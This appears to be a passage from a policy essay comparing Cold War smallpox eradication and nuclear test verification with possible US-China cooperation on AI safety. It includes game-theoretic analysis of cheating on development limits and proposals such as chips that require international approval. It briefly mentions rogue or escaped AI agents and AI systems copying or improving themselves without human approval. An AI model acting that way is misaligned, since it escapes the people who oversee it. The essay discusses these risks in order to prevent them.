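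The Soviet Union mostly gave vaccine and the United States mostly gave money and staff, so neither had to reveal much to the other. The United States and China have no obvious exchange like this to make, because both build advanced models and guard them. They could cooperate on defence by each monitoring its own companies and passing on warnings, but some defensive work would still be sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues point out that estimating how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure can require detailed knowledge of it. Limits on development would probably require inspections, and inspectors counting chips in a data centre could also learn about its hardware and security.

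Most smallpox work took place in Asia, Africa and South America, where local people bore the burden of house-to-house searches and vaccination. Limits on AI would instead apply mainly in the United States and China, where companies develop the most advanced systems.

Joint defence could include more work abroad. *the dual use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if AI improves attackers and defenders by the same factor, anyone without the defensive tools is in more danger. The post mentions small companies and the maintainers of open-source software, but the argument also applies to poorer countries. Both powers could win goodwill by helping these countries, as they did by supplying vaccine. However, security software can give its supplier access to a country's computers, so recipients might distrust it more than they distrusted vaccine.

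Health officials had considerable freedom because leaders paid little attention to smallpox, whereas AI has been a subject of summits between American and Chinese presidents since 2023. Scientists still have some room to work together. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. China has been the United States' largest foreign partner in AI safety research since 2017.

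Doctors could settle a dispute over vaccine without their countries' leaders, but only political leaders can agree to restrict a strategic technology, so their attention is not always a disadvantage.

No organisation plays the role in AI that the WHO played in smallpox eradication. The United States and China were among 30 countries that worked on an international scientific report on AI safety in 2024, but that work did not create a body that could run a campaign. The two governments also disagree about how far any international body should regulate AI.

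Even the WHO has had difficulty working with both the United States and China. According to CSIS, its staff tried to get more information about COVID-19 cases from China without damaging relations. The United States accused it of being too "China-centric" and temporarily stopped funding it. Two governments can communicate directly without a neutral body, but they would probably need one to run a programme in dozens of other countries.

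### Sharing defences with a rival

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, as a rule for deciding which technologies to develop faster. He set it out in the essay *My techno-optimism*, published in late November 2023 (Fortune, 2023). In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues for technologies that are better at protecting people than at harming them and that do not concentrate power. They should keep people safe whether or not "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

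Buterin's rule implies that a country can share such technology without arming a rival, though he does not say so explicitly. If a tool is of little use in an attack, it should matter less who has it.

The claim is strongest for finished protective goods. Buterin's examples include air filters, devices that detect airborne viruses, and wastewater monitoring for new diseases. An American air filter in a Chinese school would protect the children and give the Chinese army almost nothing, much like a dose of smallpox vaccine. But protection can indirectly help an attacker, because a state that has protected its own people against a pathogen has less to fear from using it.

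Software is a more mixed case. Bankless, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that Buterin wants to use AI for formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program behaves as its developers intended. Rivals could safely exchange many such proofs, because a proof makes a program more trustworthy without exposing a weakness. But an AI system that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, and attackers can use a list of flaws until users have installed the repairs. The two countries could therefore share patches more safely than the tools that found the flaws.

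Cooperation on DNA screening has a similar limit. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous pathogen. An attacker will look for the least careful supplier, so each country's safety depends partly on screening in the other, just as smallpox eradication depended on the last endemic country. The two governments could openly agree on who must screen and when to refuse an order. Sharing a detailed account of which sequences are dangerous, and why, would be riskier.

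The claim fails if the best defence is a more powerful general AI system. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers defence against other AI the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly (quoted in Willison, 2026). He wants such models to secure infrastructure and protect against rogue agents in real time. A model that could do this would probably also be good at attacking infrastructure, so giving it to a rival would strengthen the rival's offence too.

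Safety research can have the same side effect. Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements to train a model and can make it both safer and more capable.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) also argues that defenders could keep up with a stronger attacker. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast and ends in disaster. Buterin reasons that if the strongest AI could turn the world's forests and fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest could equip buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then.

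This assumes that the second-strongest AI stays close behind. Buterin himself doubted this in a 2024 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He said that if AI systems improve at an ever faster rate, a small lead can keep growing. A weaker AI might still install air filters, but by then the stronger one could have found another way to attack.

Commercial secrecy is another obstacle. Buterin notes that the leading projects in most of the fields he cares about, including vaccines, are proprietary. The Lister Institute kept visitors away from its smallpox vaccine production in 1968 for much the same reason.

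The United States shared safety technology with its Cold War rival in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links. These devices prevent people from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The designs could make Soviet weapons safer without making them more powerful. Bucknall and colleagues write that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons. They suggest that a country might similarly share a method of stopping AI systems from copying or improving themselves without human approval, provided it revealed nothing sensitive.

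The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* proposes a joint AI safety institute modelled on the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, which the superpowers founded in 1972. Some officials had feared that the institute would help spies, but it did only unclassified research and espionage never became a major problem. The article argues that an AI institute could work the same way because researchers already publish most work on making AI systems pursue the intended goals. Limiting the institute to open research would reduce the risk of espionage, but also the benefit if companies kept their most useful methods secret.

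### When breaking a limit pays

Limits on AI development create a temptation to cheat that the smallpox campaign did not. In the assurance game used earlier for smallpox, each power received 7 if both cooperated, −3 if it cooperated alone and 0 if it did not cooperate. Suppose the United States and China agree to limit AI development and the payoffs are the same, except that a country that breaks the limit while the other keeps it gains a lead worth 9. The first number in each cell is the American payoff.

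| | China keeps the limit | China breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **United States keeps the limit** | 7, 7 | −3, 9 |
| **United States breaks the limit** | 9, −3 | 0, 0 |

If China keeps the limit, the United States gets 9 by breaking it and 7 by keeping it. If China breaks the limit, the United States gets 0 by breaking it too and −3 by keeping it. China faces the same payoffs, so each country does better by breaking the limit whatever the other does, and the only stable outcome is that both break it and get 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two sides acting in their own interest end up worse off than if they had both cooperated.

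Trust alone cannot solve this problem. In the original game, a country that was sure of the other's cooperation would also cooperate, but in AI development it would have even more reason to cheat, because it could gain a lead. Neither superpower could have gained a comparable lead by withdrawing from the smallpox campaign.

Buterin describes the same difficulty without using game theory. He writes that holding back technology is unstable outside a totalitarian world, because whoever cheats most and can plausibly deny it will get ahead. He accepts that restraint can work for a time and cites nuclear non-proliferation as a success so far.

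### What could make restraint stable

Verification would reduce the expected gain from cheating. Suppose one country has a probability q of detecting the other's breach early enough to drop the limit too, leaving both with 0. Breaking the limit is then worth 9(1 − q) on average. Keeping it is worth 7, so a country that expects the other to comply should also comply if q is more than 2/9, or about 22 per cent.

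This restores the assurance game, so trust matters again. If q is 50 per cent, for example, each country should keep to the limit if it thinks the other is more than 37.5 per cent likely to do so. If each expects the other to cheat, both will still break the limit.

The required chance of detection rises with the value of the lead. If breaking the limit were worth 30 instead of 9, q would have to exceed 77 per cent. Buterin's point about growing leads is a reason to think the value could be high. Detection also has to come early, because a country gains little from discovering a breach once its rival is too far ahead to catch.

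Repeated dealings could also help. If the countries face the same choice every year and a breach ends the agreement, a country that cheats gains 2 in the first year and loses 7 in every later year. Cheating therefore leaves it worse off overall, unless one breach can decide the whole contest.

A shared belief that racing harms both countries would change the payoffs. Suppose each country that breaks the limit adds a risk r of a disaster that lowers each country's payoff by 40. Breaking the limit alone is then worth 9 − 40r, which is less than the 7 each gets when both keep it if r is above 5 per cent. If the other country is already racing, joining in is worth −80r, adding the two risks together for simplicity, and holding back is worth −3 − 40r. A country would therefore hold back while the other raced only if r were above 7.5 per cent. Between 5 and 7.5 per cent, each would keep the limit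 only if it expected the other to.

Both governments would have to hold this belief. If China put the risk at 6 per cent and the United States at 1 per cent, the United States would break the limit, and China, expecting this, would break it too.

It is unclear whether even one government is that worried. Pachocki calls racing at all costs "absurd" given the stakes, but also thinks defence is a good argument for moving quickly. Trump and several prominent Chinese specialists have resisted calls to slow down.

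Buterin proposes using hardware to make cheating harder. Industrial AI chips would contain a secure component that let them run only with weekly approval from each of three international bodies. The approval would cover every chip or none, which would make it difficult for a government to exempt its own army. In an emergency, the system could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Random inspections would check that the system was working.

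The plan would work only if neither country could secretly make enough chips without the component. It would also need international bodies that both countries trust. Buterin considers it a temporary measure because he thinks what requires a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

He prefers equal limits to the strategy of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wants the United States to gain a decisive lead and then make China accept restrictions. Aschenbrenner's approach would not rely on Chinese goodwill at first, but it would give China a strong reason to keep racing until it lost.

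### The nuclear test experiment of 1988

The Joint Verification Experiment is a closer precedent for limits on AI than smallpox eradication. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban large underground nuclear tests. Shaner's *The Joint Verification Experiments as a Global Non-Proliferation Exercise* gives the limit as 150 kilotons. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the two countries had to agree on how to verify the treaty before they could ratify it. They disagreed for more than a decade.

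In December 1987 the two governments agreed to test their measuring methods together, according to a White House statement published by the Reagan Library (1988). The United States set off a nuclear explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviet Union set one off at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Scientists from both countries attended both explosions and measured them with their own equipment. *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, credits the comparison with making agreement on verification possible. The treaty came into force in 1990, 16 years after the two countries negotiated it.

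The experiment required more openness than most smallpox work. American scientists brought back rock samples from the Soviet site, and one participant told the Los Angeles Times (*Nevada A-Blast Set*) that "we have never seen Soviet yields before". The Nevada explosion cost $25 million, in the lower half of the $10 million to $60 million range for each of the site's 15 to 20 other tests a year.

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* attributes this work to the improvement in relations after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, which the scientists did not bring about. The Soviet Union also proposed smallpox eradication during a thaw, under Khrushchev, but the United States joined that campaign in 1965, while it was escalating the war in Vietnam. Limits on military technology may therefore depend more on good relations than a health campaign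 does. Joint technical work can still help once leaders want an agreement.

Limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on nuclear tests in at least one important way. The size of an explosion is a physical quantity, and 150 kilotons was the same yield in 1990 as in 1974. Governments might measure the computing power used to train an AI model, but developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with less of it.

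Buterin makes a similar criticism of a California bill that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. By his figures, the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained one of the best models for $6 million. A limit based on cost or computing power would therefore have to be revised regularly, and each revision would reopen the negotiations.

The test ban also required the two countries to give up less than a strict limit on AI would. Both could keep testing weapons below 150 kilotons, so neither gave up its nuclear arsenal or the means to improve it. The gain from cheating was probably modest. A loose limit on AI might be easier to agree on for the same reason, but it would prevent less harm.

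Some of the experiment's methods could still transfer to AI. Each side used its own instruments, so neither had to rely on its rival's equipment. Bucknall and colleagues warn that when countries develop a checking system together, one of them could hide a flaw that would let it fake compliance. They suggest developing such systems in public and paying people to find flaws.

The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over one another's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Inspectors in an AI data centre could similarly work under rules that specify in advance what they are allowed to see.

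### The case for and against relying on smallpox

The best reason to use smallpox as a model is that the superpowers cooperated for more than a decade without trusting each other or settling their other disputes. CSIS emphasises that each could pursue its own interests through the WHO. The Soviet Union promised vaccine only one year at a time, and laboratories in other countries tested it. The United States joined seven years after the Soviet proposal and still made a large contribution.

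The campaign also succeeded despite serious Soviet deception. The secret weapons programme and the hidden outbreak at Aralsk did not make the donated vaccine less useful to people in India or Afghanistan. This makes smallpox a good precedent for the kinds of joint defence against AI that could also work despite deception. A genuine software patch protects its users even if the country that supplied it is secretly building dangerous systems, and a true warning about an escaped AI agent is useful whatever the sender's motives.

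But smallpox is an unusually favourable case. CSIS counts seven attempts to eradicate a human disease, and only this one has succeeded. Cooperation on disease was also well established before the Cold War. Manela quotes the bacteriologist Hans Zinsser, who wrote in 1935 that such work "placidly continues, however hostile or competitive other relationships may become". AI has no comparable tradition, and it is one of the main things the United States and China are competing over.

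The more serious objection is that the superpowers also tried to limit a dangerous technology during the smallpox campaign, and failed. They signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 without providing for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme. That treaty resembles a limit on AI development much more than the vaccination campaign does. A government that cites smallpox eradication as evidence that a rival would keep such a limit is ignoring the more relevant precedent.

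The smallpox case could also encourage too much confidence in defence alone. Vaccinators could take years because the virus had changed little. Critics told Buterin that superhuman AI might be only about six years away, too soon for defensive technology to be ready. They argued that governments would therefore also have to slow dangerous development. He called this the most compelling argument against his original essay and proposed the hardware pause in response.
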